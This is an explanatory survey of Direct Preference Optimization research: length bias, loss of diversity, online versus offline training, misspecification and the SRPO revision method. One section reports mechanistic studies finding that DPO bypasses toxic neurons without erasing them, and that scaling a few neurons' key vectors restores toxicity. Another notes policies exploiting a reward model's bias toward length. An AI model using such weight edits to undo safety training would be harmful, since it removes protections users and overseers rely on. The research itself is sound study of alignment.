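Meng and colleagues reported that SimPO achieved a length-controlled win rate of 21.5% on AlpacaEval 2 with a Mistral 7B model after basic SFT, compared with 15.1% for DPO. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the rates were 44.7% for SimPO and 40.3% for DPO. The Llama model's answers averaged 1,899 characters before training, 1,837 after DPO and 1,825 after SimPO, so DPO doesn't always make answers longer. For the Llama experiment, the model had generated both responses in each pair, and a separate reward model had chosen between them.

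### Later results on length

SimPO's advantage didn't carry over to Tülu 3. When Lambert and colleagues trained an early version of the model on UltraFeedback, its average score was 55.7 before preference training, 55.2 after DPO, and 51.8 or 52.9 after SimPO. Length-normalised DPO reached 57.3, and they used it for the final models.

That comparison is weaker than it looks. It used one setting for DPO and six for the normalised version, which scored between 46.8 and 57.3 depending on the setting. The best normalised run trained for one epoch, while the DPO run trained for three. With three epochs and everything else the same, the normalised version scored 53.4, so shorter training may explain much of the difference between the two methods.

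Developers still use length-normalised DPO. *Limite 1B* (November 2026), a technical report, describes training with it at a $\beta$ of 5 so that differences in length aren't mistaken for differences in quality. But *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) found that adding length normalisation to its own loss significantly lowered scores on MT-Bench and Arena-Hard, two judged benchmarks. According to the paper, normalisation effectively reduces $\beta$, so the harm may come from weaker regularisation rather than from the averaging itself.

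Other corrections reduce length more directly. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports answers 10% to 40% shorter along with better performance. *BA-DPO* (2026) tested several methods on MultiPref, a dataset with human labels, using models of 0.5 and 8 billion parameters. R-DPO removed between 77% and 89% of the length that DPO had added, but it overcorrected, leaving the models biased toward the shorter response on pairs where length was at issue. With the 8B model, the automatic judge's scores ranked the methods in order of length, so a lower score for a shorter answer was weak evidence of lower quality.

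The preference labels themselves can make answers longer. Geng and colleagues trained two models on the same responses with different labels. The model trained on labels from GPT-4o wrote about 200 characters more per answer than the one trained on labels that always favoured the larger generator's response. Longer answers are sometimes better, but a developer cannot learn how often by adjusting $\alpha$ or $\beta$.

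### Less variety

Preference training can also make a model's answers more alike. Suppose the reference model writes two equally good story openings half the time each, and 57% of labellers prefer the first. Under Bradley–Terry, that is a reward gap of 0.3. With $\beta$ at 1, the formula for the best policy gives the first opening a probability of 57%, matching the labellers. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the gap becomes 3 in log odds and the probability rises to 95%, even though only a small majority prefers that opening.

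*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) found that responses to the same prompt varied much less after RLHF than after SFT. The RLHF models were trained with PPO, so the result is relevant to DPO only through the objective the two methods share. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) selects each preference pair from a pool of responses to one prompt, with an unusual but good response as chosen and a common but poor one as rejected. Compared with standard methods, this gave 45.6% more variety in invented personas and 74.6% more in stories at similar win rates, so some of the lost variety is avoidable.

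Tülu 3 reports a HumanEval score that counts a programming problem as solved if any of ten attempts works, which favours a model whose attempts differ. DPO lowered this score from 86.2 to 83.9 for the 8B model but raised it from 95.7 to 97.2 for the 405B model. Without scores for single attempts, we can't tell whether the 8B model's attempts became more alike or just worse.

### Removed or bypassed?

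When a DPO-trained model stops producing something unwanted, training may have removed the ability or only made the model less likely to use it. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Lee, Bai and colleagues trained GPT-2 medium with DPO to prefer harmless continuations to toxic ones, then examined the model's internals to see which had happened.

Their analysis concerns the model's feed-forward layers. Each neuron $i$ in such a layer has a key vector $k_i$, which determines when it becomes active, and a value vector $v_i$, which it adds to the model's hidden state. For a hidden vector $h$, the layer's output is

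$$\sum_i f(k_i \cdot h)\, v_i,$$

where $f$ is close to zero for negative inputs. To find the neurons that promote toxic text, Lee and colleagues trained a linear classifier to recognise toxicity from hidden vectors, then looked for value vectors pointing in the same direction. Many of these made swear words more likely.

DPO hardly changed those value vectors, which suggests that it had not erased the behaviour. Small changes across many weights had shifted the hidden vectors away from the regions that activate the toxic neurons. Suppose a neuron's activation was 2 before training and the shift reduces it to 0.2. The neuron would add a tenth as much toxic content, although its value vector is the same. Multiplying its key vector by ten would undo the reduction. Lee and colleagues scaled up the key vectors of a few toxic neurons in this way, and the model became about as toxic as it had been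 before DPO.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues dispute part of this account in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2025). Reactivating a few neurons can restore toxicity even if DPO didn't reduce it by silencing those neurons. They therefore measured how much each neuron's change in activation moved the hidden state along the toxic direction, in GPT-2 medium and three larger models with up to 8 billion parameters. The toxic neurons accounted for only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect. The rest came from small activation shifts across the feed-forward layers, with some neurons pushing the hidden state less in the toxic direction and others pushing it more in the opposite direction. Reproducing these shifts by editing activations, without changing the weights, reduced toxicity more than DPO did.

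The two studies agree that there is a bypass but disagree about where it is. The measurements by Yang and colleagues are the better evidence on how DPO lowers toxicity, because they cover every neuron in these layers and more than one model, while the scaling experiment is the better evidence that the ability survives. Both studies concern toxic continuations, a narrow behaviour with a direction that a linear classifier can find, but a habit such as giving in to a user's objection may not have such a direction.

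## Fixed pairs compared with fresh samples and reinforcement learning

A fixed dataset contains comparisons between responses that people or models wrote before training began. As DPO changes the policy, the policy starts to write different responses that the dataset doesn't compare. For example, a model that has learned to avoid curt answers may write two kinds of long answer, one accurate and one padded, without having trained on any pair that compares the two. Fresh samples can fill this gap if there is a way to score them. Most experiments have found that they help, though researchers still disagree about why.

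### Coverage

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, describe the gap in terms of coverage, which is how well the responses in the data represent those a policy would write. They assume that the reference model wrote the pairs, and measure a policy's coverage by

$$\max_{y}\ \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

If the largest ratio is 50, the policy produces some response 50 times as often as the reference model did. A mistake about that response's quality hardly affected the fit to the data, but it counts 50 times as much under the policy.

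Global coverage means that the ratio stays below some limit for every policy training could produce. Local coverage requires this only of policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs global coverage, while local coverage is enough for RLHF. The best policy under the RLHF objective scores at least as well as the reference model, which pays no KL penalty, so its own penalty can't exceed its gain in reward. If the reward model's scores lie between $-R$ and $R$, the gain is at most $2R$ and the KL divergence at most $2R/\beta$. DPO's implicit reward has no such limits. (Local coverage is still a stronger condition than the one in Raheja and Pochhi's summary, where the data need to cover only the best policy's responses. Song and colleagues conjecture that this wouldn't be enough for RLHF.)

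As the example about Australia's capital showed, policies with the same DPO loss can differ greatly in quality, even when the implicit reward is almost right for typical responses. In the train example, suppose the reference model answers "16:15" half the time, "quarter past four" half the time, and "16:05" once in a million. The two right answers are equally good, and the dataset compares only those two. A policy that gives each right answer 30% of the time and "16:05" 40% of the time has the same loss as the reference model. With $\beta$ at 0.1, its implicit reward for each right answer is only 0.05 too low, yet it gives many travellers the wrong time. Its KL divergence is 4.9, which lowers the RLHF objective by 0.49. This policy would do better than the reference model under that objective only if the reward model scored "16:05" more than 1.2 points above the right answers.

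In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) prove more generally that a policy that minimises the DPO loss still minimises it if, for each prompt, all the responses in the dataset lose the same share of their probability to responses outside the dataset.

The theory explains the direction of the difference better than its size. Global coverage is unrealistic for a language model. If a policy always produced the earlier 200-token response, in which each token had a probability of 0.9, the probability ratio for that response would be about 1.4 billion. Local coverage can also be poor. With $R$ at 1 and $\beta$ at 0.1, the KL limit is 20, which allows ratios of nearly 500 million.

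Fresh samples can help keep the policy close to the reference model, even without labels. Song and colleagues add a KL penalty to the DPO loss and estimate it from the policy's own new responses. (Their method, HyPO, is unrelated to Yuan and colleagues' method of the same name.) On Reddit summaries, Pythia 2.8B had a win rate of 50.5% with the penalty and 44.4% with plain DPO, and its KL divergence was 49 rather than 69. PPO did better than both in an earlier study with a similar set-up, so staying close to the reference model probably accounts for only part of RLHF's advantage.

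### Two comparisons from 2024

In early 2024, DPO models did well on academic benchmarks, while the best-known commercial chatbots relied on reinforcement learning. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods on dialogue, safety and programming.

The safety experiment used Llama-2-7B and a public dataset that labels responses for both safety and helpfulness. PPO raised the share of safe responses from 41.6% to 99.5%, while DPO raised it to only 55.4%. Much of this gap came from the data. Fine-tuning the model on the dataset's safe responses before DPO brought the figure to 71.8%. Dropping pairs of two unsafe responses brought it to 80.8%, and dropping pairs of two safe ones as well brought it to 95.8%. This fits the earlier refusal experiment, where pairing two responses of the same type also did damage. After four rounds of DPO on the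 model's own responses, ranked by a reward model, 99.9% of its responses were safe. But they were much less helpful than PPO's, scoring −2.96 against 1.69 on a scale where the dataset developers' own model scores zero.

DPO did worse on programming. On CodeContests, a set of competition problems, PPO raised the pass rate of a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model from 15.2% to 22.4%. Training with DPO on the dataset's correct and incorrect programs reduced the pass rate to zero, and iterated DPO scored 3.2%. The zero looks more like a failed training run than a limit of the method, since Xu and colleagues describe the model's output as meaningless snippets.

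PPO also needed careful tuning. On the introductory problems of a second programming test, a basic version with batches of 64 cut the pass rate from 38.6% to 18.0%. Larger batches, normalised advantages and a slowly updated reference model raised it to 44.4%. In dialogue, PPO had a modest advantage over DPO. GPT-4 preferred PPO's response 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, with ties in the rest. The study is good evidence that well-tuned PPO beat DPO as people usually ran it at the time, but it can't isolate the effect of fresh samples because the two methods differ in many other ways.

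*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) came closer by using one loss, IPO, for both online and offline training. Tang and colleagues used a preference model with 11 billion parameters in place of human labellers. In offline runs, they trained the policy directly on pairs labelled by this model. In online runs, they first trained a smaller preference model on the same pairs, then used it to label the policy's new responses throughout training. Both kinds of run eventually over-optimised, so they compared policies at equal KL divergence. The online policies generally had higher win rates, and their peak win rate was higher on all four datasets.

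They then saved every pair from an online run and trained a new policy on those pairs offline. Keeping the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run. Shuffling them slightly did no harm, but fully randomising the order removed most of the online run's advantage on three of the four datasets. The order of the comparisons therefore matters as well as their content.

Better responses alone didn't help much either. When both responses in each pair came from a finished online policy, offline training barely improved on the SFT model. Pairs with at least one response from the SFT model worked better. This is hard to reconcile with delta learning, which succeeded with pairs from two other models. Tang and colleagues' main experiments used T5 models with 770 million parameters, much smaller and older than Olmo 3. On most tasks, the gap between online and offline training narrowed slowly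 as they increased the policy's size to 11 billion parameters.

Their offline policies also ranked the dataset's pairs with 60% to 70% accuracy, while the online policies stayed at or below 50%. But the online policies wrote better responses.

### Iterative and semi-online DPO

DPO can use fresh samples without any change to its loss. The procedure is a loop:

1. **Sample.** A copy of the policy, called the generator, writes several responses to each prompt.
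2. **Score.** A reward model rates the responses, or a checker marks them right or wrong.
3. **Pair.** The highest-scoring response becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. With a checker, the software picks a correct and an incorrect response at random and skips the prompt if all of them are correct or all are wrong.
4. **Train.** The policy takes $s$ update steps on these pairs with the DPO loss.
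5. **Refresh.** The software copies the policy's new weights into the generator, and optionally into the reference model, then starts again.

Training is fully online if $s$ is 1 and offline if the generator never changes. Iterative DPO usually refreshes the generator only after a full pass through the prompts, while semi-online DPO refreshes it more often.

Refreshing the reference model each round weakens the restraint on the policy. In the ideal case, each round multiplies a response's probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales. With the same rewards, $n$ rounds give the same result as one round with $\beta/n$, so ten rounds at $\beta = 1$ move the policy as far as one round at $\beta = 0.1$.

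Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, varied $s$ while training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They compared DPO with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that needs no critic. GRPO samples a group of responses to one prompt and subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward. If two of eight attempts are correct, and correct answers earn 1 and incorrect answers 0, the correct attempts get 0.75 and the others −0.25. Training then makes responses with positive values more likely and those with negative values less likely.

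They trained separate models for mathematics, using a checker, and for chat, using a reward model. The AlpacaEval 2 chat column gives length-controlled win rates.

| Training | Generator refreshed | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | never | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | every 100 steps | 58.9 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO | every 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
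| Semi-online DPO | every 5 steps | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | every step | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | every step | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

In mathematics, refreshing every 100 steps worked as well as refreshing at every step, and the differences between the semi-online and online methods were within the noise. Offline DPO also improved the model, which makes the collapse on CodeContests look even less typical. However, offline DPO gained only about half as much as the other methods, even though its pairs came from the starting model and were therefore on-policy at the first update.

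Chat training was more sensitive to stale samples. It used only 1,000 prompts, so 32 steps covered all of them. Refreshing every 100 steps made training too unstable. The acceptable delay presumably depends on how far the policy moves in that time, so a value of $s$ that works for one task may fail for another.

Fresh samples seem to have prevented the familiar problem of chosen responses losing much of their probability. Lanchantin and colleagues added an SFT term on the chosen responses in mathematics and found no benefit, which they attribute to those responses losing little probability without it. But responses to mathematics problems could still become extremely short if the reference model stayed fixed, and chat responses grew longer as training exploited the reward model's bias towards length.

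The chat experiment used an external reward model, so the scores on new responses added new information about preferences. The benefit of fresh samples is harder to explain in Tang and colleagues' experiments, because the preference model was trained on the same pairs as the offline policy.

### Do DPO and RLHF share an optimum?

A reward model can lose information from the preference pairs it is trained on but cannot add any, and sampling from a policy adds no human judgements. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that RLHF and DPO give the same policy under ideal conditions. The reward model and the policy must be able to represent the same set of rewards, training must find the exact optimum at each stage, and the policy network must be able to represent that optimum.

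The last condition is the one that Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, reject. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Each setting of the policy's weights gives one implicit reward function. A network has far fewer weights than there are possible responses, so these functions form a small subset of all reward functions.
2. If the true reward lies in this subset, DPO with unlimited data recovers it, and the number of times each pair appears makes no difference.
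3. Otherwise DPO has to compromise. It chooses the weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$\sum_{x,y,y'} n(x,y,y')\;\mathrm{KL}\big(p^*(y \succ y' \mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(y \succ y' \mid x)\big),$$

where $n$ is the number of times the dataset compares $y$ with $y'$, $p^*$ is the true probability that a labeller prefers $y$, and $p_\theta$ is the probability under the implicit reward.

4. The counts $n$ are therefore weights in the compromise. Two datasets with the same labellers and the same responses can give different policies if they repeat the pairs in different proportions.

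An extreme case is a policy with a single adjustable weight, which makes long answers more or less likely for every prompt. Half the prompts ask for mathematics, where 73% of labellers prefer the long answer, and half ask for advice, where 73% prefer the short one. If the dataset has four pairs for each mathematics prompt and one for each advice prompt, the best single fit is a 64% preference for long answers, and DPO makes all answers longer. If the proportions are reversed, DPO makes them all shorter. RLHF with an accurate reward model would change nothing, because any gain on one type of prompt would cancel the loss on the other.

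DPO can even lower the average reward below its starting value. Gopalan and colleagues construct a case with three responses in which an unbalanced dataset has this effect. The reference model in that case produces all three equally often, so global coverage isn't enough to prevent the drop. This doesn't contradict Song and colleagues, whose guarantee assumes that the implicit reward is already accurate on typical responses.

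The proposed repair, AuxDPO, gives every response in the dataset an extra adjustable number $\delta$, which changes the margin to

$$m_{\text{aux}} = m + \delta_w - \delta_l.$$

The extra numbers $\delta$ are meant to account for whatever part of the true reward the policy can't represent, so that training doesn't distort the weights to fit it. Without a restriction, these numbers could fit every label and the policy would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore penalises the squared length of the average of $\delta\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over the dataset's responses. When this average is zero, adding the $\delta$ values to the rewards wouldn't change the direction in which RLHF first moves the policy.

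Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. IPO and DPO-Positive reached about 32%. These are large gains, but the comparison doesn't include an RLHF model, so it doesn't show whether AuxDPO reaches the solution it was designed to reach.

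The proof also holds only for a large $\beta$, which keeps the policy near the reference model, whereas many of the runs described earlier used a $\beta$ of 0.1 or 0.01. In addition, a network with billions of weights may be able to fit all of the roughly 60,000 pairs in a typical dataset, in which case it would not need to compromise between training pairs. Misspecification is a sound objection to the claim that DPO and RLHF are equivalent, but it is much less certain how much of the gap between real models it explains.

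### Why a reward model can still help

Swamy and colleagues looked for the cause of the gap between online and offline training in a setting where their own theorem suggests there should be none. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using the same starting checkpoint, pairs and DPO settings for both kinds of training. In the online runs, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, and a reward model trained on the original pairs picked the best and the worst. Online DPO beat offline DPO by 10 to 12 points across different dataset sizes. It also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO.

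Nearly tripling the number of prompts for the online runs made almost no difference, so the gain didn't come just from more training examples. But the reward model predicted preferences on held-out pairs better than the policy's implicit reward did, though both started from the same checkpoint.

Swamy and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning has an advantage because judging a summary is simpler than writing one. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from less data, so the reward model can find a simple rule that fits the pairs. Reinforcement learning then needs to search only the policies that are best under some simple rule. DPO has to learn to write directly from the same limited data, so it searches among many more policies. With unlimited pairs, the advantage should disappear.

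This predicts that online training won't help when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested the prediction on two-word summaries, where online DPO improved the win rate by about one point at most. They also tested it by rewarding summaries for their overlap with a human-written reference summary, which a judge can measure only by knowing the reference. Online DPO didn't help there, but another pass of offline DPO did, so the policy still had room to improve.

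The second test is more convincing, because a theory based on coverage would also predict a small gap for two-word summaries. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than long ones, so the pairs cover the possibilities better. Both tests used small models and a single task, but no other explanation the researchers considered fits all their results as well.

### Costs and use in released models

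Offline DPO is the cheapest of these methods to run because it generates no text during training.

| Method | New responses | Needed besides the policy | Responses used in each update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | none | reference model's log probabilities, computed once | one pair per prompt |
| Semi-online DPO | in batches, every $s$ steps | reference model, and a reward model or checker | one pair per prompt |
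| Online DPO | every step | same as semi-online DPO | one pair per prompt |
| GRPO | every step | same as semi-online DPO | the whole group |
| PPO | every step | same, plus a critic | all sampled responses |

Semi-online DPO saves time because separate machines can generate all the responses for the next $s$ steps in parallel. Lanchantin and colleagues used 32 GPUs for training and 8 for generation in their single-task runs. DPO also needs less memory than GRPO in each update because it trains on two responses instead of a whole group, but it discards the other responses generated. These comparisons exclude the cost of the original labels, which can exceed the cost of computation when people write them.

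The Allen Institute for AI trained Olmo 3's Think models with DPO between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. This order makes sense because methods such as GRPO provide no training signal when every attempt in a group fails. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has only an 8% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts. If earlier training raises its success rate to 10%, that chance rises to 57%.

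OLMo 2's reinforcement learning stage rewarded only checkable answers, so the model relied mainly on DPO for other tasks, such as open-ended chat. Fresh samples can also be scored without a checker, however. Lanchantin and colleagues used online DPO to train one model on both mathematics and chat, with a checker for mathematics and a reward model for chat. It did about as well on each task as models trained on that task alone. The model trained only on chat fell from 47.4 to 35.0 on Math500.

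Two models from 2026, Instella-MoE and Limite 1B, were also trained with DPO. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, used on-policy reinforcement learning instead of offline training, as Swamy and colleagues note. The developers of all these models publish their weights and much of their method, so the models are a poor guide to how the largest commercial laboratories train theirs.

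## Learning to answer and to revise from the same pairs

In most datasets, the prompt in a DPO pair is just the user's request, so training changes $\pi(y \mid x)$ and gives the model no draft to improve. The model's skill at revision must therefore come from pretraining, SFT, or the effect of training on direct answers, which updates the same weights. Using revisions as chosen responses doesn't change this, because the draft still isn't in the prompt.

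Revision is worth learning because an early mistake can lead to errors in the rest of a response, and revising lets the model start again with the whole draft as context. The obvious way to teach revision is to fine-tune on drafts paired with corrected versions. In *Self-Improving Robust Preference Optimization*, Choi, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) argue that such data are expensive and that the model may learn to predict the corrected version from the prompt alone, ignoring the draft.

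SRPO, a method developed at the AI company Cohere, needs only ordinary preference pairs. It trains the model on each pair in the usual way and also trains it to revise the rejected response into the chosen one.

### A game between the answer and its revision

SRPO starts from a game between two policies. The answering policy $\pi$ writes a draft $y_1$ from the prompt. The revising policy $\pi_\dagger$ reads the prompt and the draft and writes a revision $y_2$. The objective is

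$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{\pi_\dagger}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\,p(y_2 \succ y_1 \mid x) \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\dagger \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) \;+\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)\Big],$$

where $p(y_2 \succ y_1 \mid x)$ is the probability that a labeller prefers the revision to the draft. The revising policy maximises this probability. The answering policy minimises it, so it does best with drafts that are hard to improve. Each KL term penalises its own policy for moving away from the reference model. The signs differ because one policy maximises the expression and the other minimises it.

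Games of this kind usually require training the two policies against each other, which is slow and can be unstable. Choi and colleagues avoid this with the same kind of algebra used to derive DPO from RLHF.

For a fixed draft, the revising policy faces the RLHF objective with $p(y_2 \succ y_1 \mid x)$ as the reward. The best policy therefore has the familiar form:

$$\pi_\dagger^*(y_2 \mid x, y_1) = \frac{1}{Z(x,y_1)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\,\exp\!\big(p(y_2 \succ y_1 \mid x)/\beta\big).$$

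Write $\Delta(y \mid c)$ for the change in a response's log probability since the start of training, when the model reads the context $c$. Taking logarithms gives

$$p(y_2 \succ y_1 \mid x) = \beta\,\Delta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) + \beta \log Z(x, y_1).$$

DPO removes its $Z$ by subtracting the rewards of two responses. Here the second response can be the draft itself. A revising policy may return the draft unchanged, and a labeller who compares a text with itself has no preference, so the probability is ½:

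$$\tfrac12 = \beta\,\Delta(y_1 \mid x, y_1) + \beta \log Z(x, y_1).$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the revision identity:

$$p(y_2 \succ y_1 \mid x) = \tfrac12 + \beta\,\big[\Delta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) - \Delta(y_1 \mid x, y_1)\big].$$

The identity holds for any pattern of preferences, including cycles, because its derivation doesn't assume that each response has a hidden score. DPO's equation relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which does make that assumption.

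In the train example, suppose the draft says 16:05, and the reference model repeats this in 80% of cases and corrects it to 16:15 in 10%. If every labeller prefers 16:15 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the bracket must equal 5. The odds of correcting the time rather than repeating it then rise by a factor of $e^5$, or about 148, from 1/8 to about 19. If only 75% of labellers preferred 16:15, the bracket would be 2.5 and the odds would rise by a factor of about 12.

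### From the game to a loss

The best answering policy follows from the same quantity. Once the revising policy has done its best, a draft $y$ is worth $\beta \log Z(x,y)$ to it. This is large when the reference model, shown that draft, often writes something better. The answering policy wants this value to be small, and its best solution is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x,y)}.$$

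So $\log Z(x,y)$ equals $-\Delta(y \mid x)$ plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Substituting this into the equation for $p(y_2 \succ y_1 \mid x)$ links the two policies. Writing the result once with $y_1$ as the draft and once with $y_2$ as the draft, then subtracting, removes the constant:

$$p(y_2 \succ y_1 \mid x) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac{\beta}{2}\big[\Delta(y_2 \mid x) - \Delta(y_1 \mid x) + \Delta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) - \Delta(y_1 \mid x, y_2)\big].$$

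(The general formula in the paper has the first two terms the wrong way round, but the training loss has them in this order.)

The rest is regression. For each pair, SRPO treats the probability that the chosen response wins as 1 and penalises the squared error in both identities. The first loss trains answering and revising together:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{joint}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w \mid x) - \Delta(y_l \mid x) + \Delta(y_w \mid x, y_l) - \Delta(y_l \mid x, y_w)] - 1\big)^2\Big].$$

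The second trains revising alone, once with each response as the draft:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rev}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w \mid x, y_l) - \Delta(y_l \mid x, y_l)] - \tfrac12\big)^2 + \big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w \mid x, y_w) - \Delta(y_l \mid x, y_w)] - \tfrac12\big)^2\Big].$$

The full loss is $(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{joint}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rev}}$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Like IPO's squared loss, it has finite targets, so the gaps can't grow without limit.

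One network plays both parts. It acts as the answering policy when its context contains only the prompt, and as the revising policy when the context also contains a draft. A single pair is enough to fill every context:

| Context | Response scored | Training pushes it | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | chosen | up | joint |
| Prompt | rejected | down | joint |
| Prompt and rejected draft | chosen | up | joint and revision |
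| Prompt and rejected draft | rejected | down | revision |
| Prompt and chosen draft | chosen | up | revision |
| Prompt and chosen draft | rejected | down | joint and revision |

The model learns to replace a poor draft from the third and fourth rows, and to keep a good draft instead of swapping it for something worse from the last two. These two skills correspond to the two rates that determine accuracy after revision. A dataset of only bad drafts and their corrections would not train the model to keep good drafts.

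DPO needs only the first two rows. The other four also include a draft in the context, so scoring all six means processing roughly three to five times as many tokens per pair, depending on the prompt's length.

### What a single pair leaves open

The joint loss constrains only the sum of the answering and revising terms. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the loss on a pair is zero when the bracket reaches 10, even if the answering terms contribute all of it and the revising terms none. This probably explains why, when Choi and colleagues varied $\alpha$, the joint loss alone wasn't enough for the best performance, while the revision loss alone nearly matched it. Combining the two losses helped a little, mostly on prompts unlike the training data.

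A model can satisfy the revision loss without learning anything new about using a draft. If training widens the difference between the chosen and rejected log probabilities by 5 in every context, whatever the draft, it satisfies all the terms above exactly. So the complaint that a model can ignore the draft under supervised fine-tuning also applies to SRPO when each prompt has one pair.

More comparisons per prompt would rule this out. If every labeller prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, each gap should be 5. A change that ignored the draft would make the gap between A and C 10, because that gap must equal the sum of the other two.

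### Three responses and two datasets

Developers choose which responses to compare, and that choice affects what DPO and IPO learn. Choi and colleagues also claim that, in theory, it doesn't affect what SRPO learns, which is why the method's name includes "robust".

Their example has one prompt and three possible responses. The table gives the probability that a labeller prefers the row's response to the column's.

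| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First** | 50% | 99% | 30% |
| **Second** | 1% | 50% | 25% |
| **Third** | 70% | 75% | 50% |

The third response is the natural winner because it beats both of the others, but whether it has the highest average chance of winning depends on how often the dataset samples each response. If the dataset samples the three equally often, their average chances of winning are about 0.60, 0.25 and 0.65 respectively, so the third ranks highest. If 70% of the samples are the second response and 15% are each of the others, the averages become 0.81, 0.39 and 0.71. The first response now ranks highest because it almost always beats the second, which makes up most of the samples.

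IPO's best policy depends directly on these averages. DPO fits Bradley–Terry scores instead, but here those scores put the first and third responses in the same order as the averages do. With $\beta$ at 1, a reference model that writes each response a third of the time, and unlimited data, the formulas give these policies:

| Method | Sampling | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | even | 36% | 26% | 38% |
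| IPO | 70% second response | 39% | 26% | 35% |
| DPO | even | 41% | 7% | 53% |
| DPO | 70% second response | 63% | 6% | 31% |
| SRPO | either | 36% | 26% | 39% |

Choi and colleagues trained on 10,000 sampled pairs from each distribution and saw the same pattern. IPO and DPO switched to the first response, and SRPO kept the third, with small differences due to the finite sample.

The reason is that IPO gives each response a single score, while SRPO has a separate distribution for every draft. To match the table, IPO would have to score the first response 0.49 above the second and the third 0.20 above the first. That would put the third 0.69 above the second, but the table requires a gap of 0.25. No set of scores fits all three preferences, so IPO's fit is a compromise that gives more weight to comparisons that appear more often. SRPO can fit all three exactly, so the frequencies don't affect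 its result.

But a real network shares its weights across all prompts and drafts, so it may have to compromise, as in the argument about misspecification. No method can fit a comparison the dataset leaves out.

*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) studies nearly the same game and gives an example in which the omission matters. Three equal groups of labellers rank three options from best to worst as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two thirds of the labellers prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. If the dataset never compares A with C, a fitted reward puts A first. Leaving out a different comparison would put B or C first.

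The best revising policy in this case turns A into C, C into B and B into A. A majority of labellers prefers each revision to its draft, but three revisions lead back to the start. So a model can be good at improving drafts, by the majority's judgement, without its tenth revision being better than its first. The cycle is still useful to an individual user. Someone whose favourite is A, and who starts from a random option, has a 67% chance of seeing it by the second attempt and always sees it by the third. With independent random draws, the chances are 56% and 70%.

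### Summaries revised up to five times

Choi and colleagues ran their main experiments on LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, using the Reddit summarisation data from the DPO experiments. They fine-tuned the model on 116,000 human-written examples, then trained separate copies with SRPO, DPO and IPO on 93,000 preference pairs. Each copy wrote a summary and then revised it up to five times, with its latest summary in the prompt. GPT-4 compared the results with human-written summaries on 1,024 Reddit posts and 1,024 news articles from the XSum dataset.

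SRPO's summaries improved with revision and were best after four rounds on Reddit posts and five on XSum. Revision did not improve DPO's or IPO's summaries. After five revisions on XSum, SRPO had a win rate of 90%, 15 points above DPO. The gap between the methods was smaller on Reddit posts.

A later experiment used Llama-3.1-8B, trained on 64,000 UltraFeedback pairs and tested on the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard. GPT-4o compared each model's answers with those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's own chat version. SRPO reached its best win rate, 56%, after one revision. It led DPO and IPO by 4 points without revision and by 6 points after one. Every model's win rate fell with further revisions.

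The direct comparisons between SRPO and the other methods are more informative about where the advantage lies. (RPO here is DPO with an added SFT term, unrelated to the method for vision-language models.)

| SRPO's win rate against | Neither model revises | Both revise once |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 53.7% | 67.5% |
| IPO | 51.1% | 57.5% |
| RPO | 51.3% | 58.3% |
| SimPO | 63.1% | 74.9% |

On 500 prompts, a result near 50% has a standard error of about 2 points. SRPO's direct answers were therefore about as good as those of IPO and RPO, and perhaps slightly better than DPO's. Learning to revise didn't make direct answers worse, which matters because the same weights have to do both.

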